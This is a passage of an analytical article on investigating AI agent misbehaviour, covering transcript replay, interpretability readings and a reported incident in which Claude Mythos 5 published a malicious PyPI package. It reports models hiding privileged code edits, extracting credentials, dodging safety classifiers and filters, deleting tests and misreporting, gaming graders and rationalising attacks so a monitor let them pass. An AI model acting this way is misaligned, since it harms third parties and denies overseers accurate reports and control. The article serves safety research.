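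The ranking from Kimi's own justifications was different. Kimi cited protecting investors in every disclosure and ethics in 84%, yet telling Kimi that investors faced no risk lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 54%.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds the edits into its design by using three versions of each scenario, all with the same goal, mailbox and tools. The first version opens all the messages for the model and adds a note identifying a harmful action as the only way to preserve its goal. The second removes the note, and the third also leaves the messages unopened. The harmful action requires an identifier found only in the messages, so a model that completes it must have had the relevant facts in its context, though it may not have understood them.

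### How a rerun can mislead

A replay often can't use the original tools, because repeating an action such as deleting a database could do real damage. A tool published by Dreadnode lets users edit text, tool results or the system prompt before resampling a request, but it runs no tools during the replay, so the reviewer sees only the agent's next action. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* uses a simulator to answer each tool call so that the run can continue. In these runs, models sometimes attempted the harmful action early, then reversed course and refused, which a replay that ended at the first attempt would miss.

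Starting a replay too late causes a different error, because the text kept from the original run can already carry the influence of whatever was deleted. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint, then copied increasing amounts of its resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Agents accumulate such text quickly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), on why small models repeat a call that has just failed, notes that almost every agent framework adds the agent's past actions to its context word for word.

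If the database agent has already written "old copy, safe to remove", it may delete the database no matter how the reviewer edits its instructions. She can look for the point where deletion became likely by rerunning the transcript from different turns. If the agent deletes the database in 5% of runs from turn 10 and 80% from turn 20, she can try turn 15 next and keep halving the range. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests this kind of search for long transcripts.

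Models may also notice that someone has altered the transcript. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to text they generated themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models by asking them whether someone had inserted any of their earlier turns. A reviewer could ask the same question after the original transcript and after the edited one, but a model might react to an edit without reporting it.

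A dummy edit is a better check because it acts as a control, like a random direction in a steering test. She could reword an irrelevant sentence of about the same length and see whether deletions fall as much as they do without the deadline. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial rewording altered some behaviour, such as changing a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

Grading also introduces errors. Researchers can check a server log to see whether the agent deleted a database, but they usually have another model judge whether a reply amounts to blackmail or disclosure. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rates for two versions of a transcript were 45% and 20%, the measured rates would be 46% and 26%, and the difference would shrink from 25 points to 20. The error can be worse if an edit changes how the replies are worded,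 because the judge may make more mistakes on one version than on the other.

### How often, and why this time

The rates of 45% and 20% describe what the agent tends to do. A reviewer who has to assign responsibility wants to know whether the deadline caused the one deletion that happened. Ignoring sampling error, the two rates only give a range for the probability that this deletion would not have happened without the deadline:

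lower limit = (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.45 ≈ 56%

upper limit = 100%

The lower limit assumes that every run that deletes the database without the deadline would also have deleted it with the deadline, so the deadline made the difference in 25 of the 45 deletions. The upper limit assumes that removing the deadline prevents all 45 deletions and causes 20 in runs that would otherwise have been safe. The counts allow this, though it sounds odd. More reruns would make the two rates more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

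*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines how a single episode would have gone with a different prompt. It treats an episode as a prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the final report. For a language model, this means keeping the randomness of the original run while changing the text. A saved seed helps only partly, because different sampling software can turn the same random numbers into different words, even when it produces the same outputs at the same rates over many runs. The answer for a single episode then depends on the choice of sampling software, which has nothing to do with the agent's reasons.

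### Doing without the model's word

The strongest argument for replaying transcripts is that the result doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. If an agent deleted a database while working to a deadline, reviewers can replay the transcript with and without the deadline and compare how often it deletes the database, even if the agent gave a false reason for the deletion. This evidence is weaker if the model recognises the replay as a test and behaves differently.

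Investigators still rely on what the model writes to decide what to test. *Model Incrimination*, which studies six cases of worrying agent behaviour, takes its hypotheses from the chain of thought, then tests them with edits. If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators may not think of the right edit.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effect of each edit as fact, but they expect the explanation their investigating agent builds from it to be partly wrong in many cases. A reviewer who learns that a deadline raises the deletion rate still can't tell from that whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

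*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an attempt to take that further step. Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a code library, but a type checker blocked the commit because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the checker. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding work. When asked what someone else should do in that position, it never said to leave the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

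The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model that knew it was cheating to choose the narrower option more often after cheating, but this model did not. They found no substantial evidence that it knew it was acting against the user's wishes, though they warn that it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

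## Reading internal activity during misbehaviour: Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic describes searching the model's activations for evidence that it knew it was doing something it shouldn't, which was missing in the Kimi K2 Thinking case. Researchers applied interpretability tools to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, both in training and in everyday use by staff. They concluded that the model often recognised its misbehaviour as it happened, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of this. Unlike researchers in an auditing game, they had no right answer to check this against, so the strength of their conclusion depends on whether they compared the readings with harmless cases or changed the activations to see what happened.

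Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Staff had been using early versions since 24 February, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during that time. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved those earlier versions, and the company adjusted its training several times in response. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version. Finding none is weak evidence that the training changes fixed the problem, unless Anthropic monitored a very large number of transcripts. If the final version still covered something up in one transcript per million, Anthropic would have to monitor about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a case.

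### Five episodes

The researchers relied mainly on sparse autoencoder features and descriptions from an NLA's verbaliser. All five episodes come from earlier versions of the model.

| What the model did | What it wrote | What the tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden edits.** It lacked permission to edit some files, so it put code in a configuration file that ran with privileges it was not supposed to have. It made the code disable itself afterwards and kept the changes out of the change history. | It called the approach "sneaky". A comment in the code said the cleanup would keep later file comparisons clean. | Features for backdoors and malware during planning, and for strategic manipulation during the cleanup. One description read "cleanup to avoid detection". |
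| **Credentials.** It could not sign a code change without credentials. The user objected that it had done so before, and it then searched the file system and tried to extract credentials from a running program's memory. | It first told the user that the credentials were missing. Later it suggested low-level tools for reading the memory. | Features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure. Descriptions included "longshot" and "risky". |
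| **Permission block.** A safety classifier stopped it from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. It rewrote the script so that the user could add the setting at launch. The classifier blocked this too, and the model wrote a clean script. | It agreed that the first block was right. A comment in the new script told the user to add the setting. | Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy. Descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. |
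| **Leaked answer.** A database search that was too broad returned an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval. | It reasoned that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". | No worrying features during the search. Afterwards, features for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation. |
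| **Evaluation jobs.** A researcher asked it to end one evaluation. It took down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite warnings to be careful. | Nothing reported. | Nothing reported. |

### What the labels support

In the case of the leaked answer, the tools mostly confirm what the model had written. Its remark about the interval already showed that it was disguising what it knew. The activations add some evidence about the search. No worrying features were active while the model wrote it, so Anthropic thinks the leak was an accident. Anthropic's two accounts of the episode don't quite match. In the detailed account, the model submits the leaked value, but in the summary it tries to solve the problem independently and takes care not to be too accurate.

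The readings matter more for the hidden edits, because the code comment gives an innocent reason for the cleanup and the activations suggest a different one. But code that gains forbidden privileges and then disables itself looks like malware whatever its author intends, and the features and descriptions may only reflect that resemblance. The readings make it unlikely that the model failed to register what kind of code it was writing, but they don't establish why it cleaned up. Anthropic reports no matched control for any of the five episodes, such as a session in which the model writes the same code with the owner's permission.

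For the permission block, a reviewer who looked only at the features would conclude that the model knew it was misbehaving, but the descriptions suggest it thought the workaround was acceptable because the user would make the final choice. In its detailed analysis, Anthropic finds the features consistent with the descriptions, because the features indicate that the model was getting round a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. Yet in its summary, Anthropic lists what appears to be the same episode among the cover-ups and concludes from the features that these versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive".

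Anyone who reads only the summary will miss that qualification, and the labels have already entered policy discussion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions the concealment and manipulation features when it explains why such models are harder to control.

Anthropic is more careful about the credential search. It found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, only signs that it registered them as unsafe or as crossing a boundary. It speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk. There is no activation evidence for the evaluation jobs, so we can't tell whether the model registered that its command would stop other people's work. Anthropic calls the act reckless, but says it uses the word loosely and isn't making a claim about the model's internal reasoning.

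Nobody has published how often these features are active in comparable harmless sessions. When Anthropic monitored training, it flagged a transcript if a feature's peak value was in the top 1% of values from a comparison set. A Claude-based pipeline then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. This filtering is essential when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in a million contained a cover-up and 1% of the others passed the threshold, even a feature that caught every cover-up would also flag about 10,000 other transcripts for each one it caught.

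### What made destructive actions more likely

Anthropic ran causal tests on a broader class of behaviour, in which the model took hard-to-reverse actions without proper authorisation. Examples include deleting files the user had not asked it to delete and altering a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut off real Claude Code transcripts just before the destructive action, then resampled what came next. The model was generally less likely to take the action if it first deliberated in its written reasoning.

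The researchers then steered the model with directions for emotions and character traits. They found the direction for an emotion by comparing activations on stories whose characters feel it. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. "Frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". The same pattern appeared without steering when they compared the steps before destructive actions with the steps before harmless pauses in otherwise similar transcripts.

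Both a matched comparison and a causal test support this finding, while the claims about cover-ups have neither kind of evidence. But the finding explains a tendency across many sessions and doesn't show a reviewer whether the model knew that a particular action was forbidden.

Steering also made one feature's label harder to interpret. Although a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search in the credential case, strengthening it made the model search less, and the model often stopped to refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model never considered reading the program's memory and tried ordinary means instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made misbehaviour more common, but a larger increase made it rarer.

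Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. If so, an active "unsafe code" feature might be helping to cause an action or to prevent it, and a reviewer can't tell which from the label. The credential result comes from a single transcript, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a random direction. Still, a general disturbance would not easily explain why the model refused in one condition and used ordinary means in the other.

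### Signs that the model suspected a test

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural test suite. In this automated audit, an investigating model puts the target model through simulated scenarios drawn from a list of about 1,150. The researchers removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then obtained a description of the activation at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. A grader checked the description for signs that the model suspected a test.

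The grader found such suspicion, written or unwritten, in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The figure of 29% seems to come from counting whole conversations, since 71.3% of them contained no unwritten suspicion. If one flagged turn is enough to count a conversation, the figure depends heavily on length. With flags scattered at random over 7.6% of turns, about 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one:

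1 − (1 − 0.076)⁴ ≈ 0.27

It would be a mistake to read 29% as the share of the model's behaviour that a suspicion of being tested had influenced.

This claim did have a control group of 465 transcripts from staff's real use of Claude Code, containing about 2,700 turns. The same method flagged only seven of those turns, or roughly 0.3%, so flags were more than 20 times as common in the audit. But ordinary coding sessions differ from the audit in many ways besides being real, and Anthropic accepts that false flags could be more common in high-stakes real use.

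In one audit scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model declined and wrote about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation. The verbaliser could have recognised such an obvious test on its own. Rewriting the prompts as ordinary requests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, would test this possibility better than coding sessions do.

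Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described the situation as a test. It offered only limited support, because it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Both methods clearly flagged some transcripts, including the uranium case.

To find out whether suspicion affected behaviour, researchers subtracted three directions from the activations of an early version of the model. The directions represented awareness of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and the idea of behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour rose moderately, and the model wrote less often about being tested. Cooperation with human misuse increased most. Deception hardly changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Random directions, made from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller effects or no significant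 ones. Even with the three directions subtracted, the model misbehaved less than an unmodified Claude Opus 4.6.

The test supports only the conclusion that something in those directions was making the model behave somewhat better in the audit. The directions might also represent general caution or the idea of being watched, which can affect a model's behaviour whether or not it believes the situation is artificial.

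*Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, quotes critics who doubt that good conduct in tests shows much. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the model to a candidate for the imperial Chinese civil service who would get top marks for his essays on Confucian ethics because he can predict what the examiner wants. In Yudkowsky's view, interpretability cannot yet decode even preferences as simple as a thermostat's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Anthropic treated its early findings as faults to train away rather than as warnings about machinery that nobody understands. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the system card was fairly open about how inadequate its methods would be for much more capable systems, and that he only partly shared Soares's view of current models.

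Thezvi thinks Anthropic is probably right about this model, but that a sufficiently advanced one could pass all of the same tests while being seriously misaligned. Soares's objection applies directly to the cover-ups, whose disappearance from the final version could mean that training removed the disposition behind them, or only the forms of it that Anthropic's monitoring detects.

### Unwritten reasoning about a grader

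Anthropic also reports two training episodes in which the descriptions mentioned a grader that the model never wrote about. In one, the model used macros in a task that forbade them, and set a variable called No_macro_used to true at the top of its script. In the other, it had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, on the grounds that removing a file is different from modifying it. It didn't mention the deletion in its report.

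About 10% of tokens in the second episode had descriptions that referred to grading, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. No sparse autoencoder feature for grading was active, but Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because there were so many. Their number is less reassuring than it seems, because the system prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, and the verbaliser may have repeatedly picked up traces of that sentence. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader influenced what the model did in either episode.

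### Revisions in the Mythos 5 system card

Anthropic ran that test on a version of its next Mythos model and published the result in June in its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In some coding exercises, the model was often aware of a grader without mentioning it in writing, mainly where it could most easily exploit a grader that was itself a model. Probe results matched the descriptions in those exercises, but sparse autoencoders again showed nothing.

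The researchers then subtracted directions for grader awareness from the model's internal activity and measured three of its habits: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its good conduct, and declaring that it had followed instructions. All three became rarer and the model earned less reward, while its solutions seemed largely unchanged. The habits also became rarer when researchers instead rewrote the exercises to look more like real use. Grader awareness fell only modestly in that case, so other features of the exercises must also influence the habits. The subtraction experiment suggests that grader awareness affects how the model presents its work, but it did not test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to cheat.

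Anthropic is also more cautious in the June card about what a description can establish. In April, it warned that the verbaliser may invent details, but counted repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it. In June, it added that descriptions alone don't establish that the model is reasoning about a concept or acting on it. The June card's executive summary nevertheless says Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

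In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was only checking whether the network was reachable, then split a forbidden web address into fragments to get past a filter. The tool's description identified the trick, but a programmer reading the command would have too, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added to the transcript.

Anthropic also measured suspicion of tests in three ways for Mythos 5: with probes, with NLA descriptions of 300 tokens per transcript, and by asking the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to have come from a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real use and rose when the scenario was less plausible, but they agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed suspicion. Anthropic says they may capture different aspects of suspicion, or some may be noisy or flawed. The method also differs from April's reading of one marker per turn, so the 29% can't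 serve as a baseline for judging whether Mythos 5 is more suspicious.

The steering results were weaker than in April. Subtracting the direction for behaving differently when observed clearly raised misbehaviour and reduced written suspicion, but some of the meaningless control directions affected misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Subtracting the direction for monitoring raised misbehaviour without significantly reducing written suspicion. A direction that contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation had no effect beyond the noise. Anthropic cites evidence from Aranguri and Bloom, supported by its own experiments, that this direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. The researchers used a tenth of April's steering strength and different scenarios, so the weaker result doesn't show that Mythos 5's good behaviour depended less on suspecting a test.

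## The malicious package incident: why Anthropic revised its first account

Anthropic's June system card examined how often Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested. In July, the company disclosed that the same model had attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first claimed that these statements showed what the model believed, but withdrew the claim six weeks later, after testing it with all four kinds of evidence.

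### What the model did

Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercise around a fictional firm. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access but did not limit where the model could look. A configuration mistake had left the internet accessible, and Anthropic reports that the model reached it by its 30th action, using credentials it had found in the exercise.

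A document in the exercise contained instructions for the fictional firm's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It spent most of the session on this obstacle, looking for free phone numbers, trying to use credentials for payment processors, and searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

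The model published the package at around action 1,400. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out after 1,881 actions.

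Outsiders could check this part of the story. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, says somebody posting as Boyd correctly identified the package as mlflow-ui, apparently in early August. This helps confirm what happened, but public traces can't show what the model believed when it uploaded the package.

### The accounts of July and September

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), states that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the systems gave the year as 2026.

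Only a week after it started reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic concluded that this incident and two others were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and called the models' belief arguably reasonable. But it added that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, also described Claude as believing it was inside the simulation.

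The second account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), is dated 9 September. Anthropic corrected two details the next day, including how long the package had stayed online. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. It now describes two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, in which the model keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

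The revision also changed which model looked worst. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.7, in a related incident, was the only model that had kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic had taken the models' reasoning at face value in July, so it judged Mythos 5, which wrote down an excuse, less harshly than Opus 4.7, which openly called its target real.

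The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the prompt misled the model, isolating the test environment and describing it correctly would solve most of the problem. If the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, it may do so in a correctly configured system too, and its training has to change. Some readers will have missed the revision. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covers the September assessment, still attributes the incidents to the model believing the information in its environment.

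### Written reasoning

At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, and that this would not be okay. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. This passage shows that the model had recognized that the registry might be real, and why it should not proceed if it was.

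Anthropic classified how the model's reasoning treated its tool outputs. The model described them as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, did not address whether they were real in 27%, and clearly took them as signs of the real internet in 1%, or three cases. Three cases are 1% of roughly 270, so the percentages seem to cover only part of the 1,881 actions. The researchers then showed each output, without the rest of the run, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems.

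Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, and Anthropic infers that the context of the run biased its interpretation. But the prompt in that run said there was no internet access. The separate instances had not seen that prompt, and they were asked directly whether the output was real. Anthropic said in July that these exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that trusts its prompt has some reason to discount a genuine-looking website. Giving separate instances the prompt along with each output would be a fairer comparison, but Anthropic does not report doing this.

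Even a model that trusts its prompt should change its mind given enough evidence. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds would be 128 to 99 that the internet was real. The signs in this run were not independent, because a complete replica of the internet would explain all of them at once. But a model that took that possibility seriously could have tested it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

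The model often treated evidence that the internet was real as further evidence that it was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. When it needed to pay for something in cryptocurrency, it considered that the simulation's payment processor might have a button for simulating payments. In five cases, it concluded that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Anthropic cautions that none of these five cases concerned a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that the model was indifferent to harm.

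The model may have acquired this habit in training, where it was often in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it reasoned that reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was acceptable because the website or application was fake, which it was. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain. Such a habit could lead to sincere mistakes as well as convenient ones.

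### Follow-up answers

Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, at around action 70, it acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of the answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, and to nearly zero after the first context compaction, at around action 870. It was still nearly zero when the model published the package.

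The answers moved in the wrong direction, since evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout. Anthropic thinks the high early figure suggests that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. But the share jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction, at around action 1,690, even though compaction can't have given the model any new evidence about the outside world. A reviewer who questioned the model at a single point could have concluded either that it knew about the risk or that it had no idea, depending on the point she chose.

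The model also acknowledged harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after another action (17%). Anthropic says neither effect is large, but it takes the first as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people.

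Alternatively, a promise of privacy may encourage a model to confess whether or not it has anything to confess, as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in *AuditBench*. Researchers could check this by asking the private question in a run where the environment really is simulated. If acknowledgements double there too, the increase in the incident transcript does not show that the model was suppressing a concern.

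When the model admitted some chance of harm, it usually hedged, for example by putting the chance at 10%. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, at action 81, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

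The challenge gave the model no evidence about the target, and so no reason to become more certain. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no settled belief to report and worked out a new answer each time, in which case claiming certainty was the easiest way to justify continuing.

The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on which of these is right. Even if the model sincerely believed there was a 5% chance that it would be publishing malware to a registry real people use, it was willing to take that risk to finish an exercise.

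### Edited transcripts

If the model attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and resampling.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to the upload | The model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before |
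| A line in a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica | The model never tried to upload the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs |
| A user message limiting the task to the systems it named, placed last in the context | The model stopped at once in 90% of runs |
| The same message, placed three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of runs |
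| No such message | The model never stopped |

The result in the first row is the strongest evidence against the July account, because the realistic signs changed what the model wrote but not what it did. In one run, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". However, a model can write that a target might be real while still treating that as unlikely. When the researchers followed the resampled turns with a question about real-world impact, the model acknowledged a possible impact in 17% of runs with the realistic signs and 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The signs may have been too weak to change whatever determined the model's actions.

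The explicit line in the second row gives the July account some support, because a model whose behavior did not depend on whether its victims were real would have continued at the same rate. But the line may have worked partly as an instruction, since the message in the third row stopped the model almost as reliably without mentioning whether anything was real. A test with an equally blunt line about something irrelevant would show how much of the effect came from the information, but Anthropic does not report one.

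The effect of the user message weakened quickly. The model stopped in 55% of runs one turn after the message and in 45% two turns after it. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it. Such an effect would also limit the experiments, because the reruns started from a transcript that already contained the model's earlier reasoning about the simulation. The longer reruns are further limited because another Claude model made up the tool outputs.

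Anthropic also gave other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never took the harmful step on the next turn. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it in about 80% of runs, compared with only about 23% for Mythos 5. All the models had the same misleading prompt and earlier reasoning, so these can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The comparison is rough because the other models were continuing text they had not written, which may have made them more likely to abandon the plan.

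### Activations

If the model doubted that the environment was simulated but did not write this down, its activations might contain traces of that doubt. The researchers used the T-lens to search the activations for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps". In sentences that described the environment as simulated without any hedging, they found this signal at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

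To turn these rates into a likelihood ratio, a reviewer has to assume that the model had hidden doubts in the first set of sentences and none in the control. Nobody knows whether that is so. If it is, the ratio for a single token with the signal is

11.6% / 8.2% ≈ 1.4

and would raise her estimate that the model had doubts from 50% to 59%.

A long transcript contains many such tokens, so she might be tempted to combine them. Out of 100 tokens, about 12 would have the signal and 88 would not. A token without it counts slightly against hidden doubt, with a ratio of 88.4% / 91.8%, or about 0.96. If the tokens were independent, the combined ratio would be

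1.415^11.6 × 0.963^88.4 ≈ 2

For 1,000 tokens the ratio would be nearly 1,000, enough to raise her estimate from 50% to 99.9%.

Treating twelve signals in one passage as separate evidence would create false certainty. They may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and each activation draws on the ones before it. The tokens may also share a cause unrelated to doubt. People often write "probably" when they discuss whether something is simulated, so any sentence on the subject might produce activations like these. Measuring more tokens would give a more precise estimate of that association, but it wouldn't show that the model had doubts. The control might rule this out, depending on what its sentences were about, but Anthropic describes it only as matched.

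Anthropic found a similar hint with an NLA. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but according to the NLA description, a real Stripe page had loaded.

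Anthropic reports no control for the 19%. A suitable control would apply the same NLA to runs in which Mythos 5 correctly says its environment is simulated, to see whether the signal is less common there. Anthropic has since run Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the exercise and could use the transcripts for this comparison.

Without that control, the signal has at least two innocent explanations. "Real" in a description may mean only that the page worked, or the verbaliser itself may have recognised the address of a genuine service.

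The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for descriptions suggesting rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". They counted an answer only if it contained at least ten tokens with such a signal in at least three of five repeated readings. 103 answers (4%) met this standard.

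Anthropic itself notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply be an accurate summary of the text, because in these answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have gone on with the task. Anthropic reports no comparison group for this figure either, although it did use one for its internal research model. It calls the activation evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

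### A monitor that accepted the explanation

Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incident. One of its monitors uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts of finished runs for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and a second stage then filters the results. When the monitor was given Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed.

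The monitor's mistake was much the same as the one in the July account. A reviewer can guard against it by reading the commands and their results, and writing down what she infers from them, before she reads the model's explanation. She should still read the explanation, because in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

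The 50% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often the monitor flags legitimate exercises once the reasoning is removed. Hacking looks harmful when nothing in the transcript explains it, so the monitor may flag those exercises too. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers show how serious this problem can be. They would have blocked the run during the instructions, within its first 7,000 tokens, but Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

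### Whether biased reasoning caused the attack

Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, treats the two forms of misalignment as causes, but they might equally be descriptions of what the model did. To show that biased reasoning drove the attack, researchers would need evidence that the model would have stopped if it had reasoned fairly.

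Some of Anthropic's other results count against the idea that biased reasoning was the main cause. The company scored its models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which averaged roughly 4.5 or more. But in a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21%, 22% and 39% for those three models. The scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, if biased reasoning were the main cause, the older models should have taken severely harmful actions at least as often as Mythos 5.

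A training experiment shows that developers can reduce the bias. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and trained it further with more alignment environments. In one environment, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The retrained model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released one. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now calls this a mistake. The experiment does not show that the retrained model would have refused to upload the package. Anthropic also says it has not found a definitive root cause.

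### Which evidence deserves trust

Anthropic still trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It considers resampling and interpretability results more uncertain because both depend on details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation.

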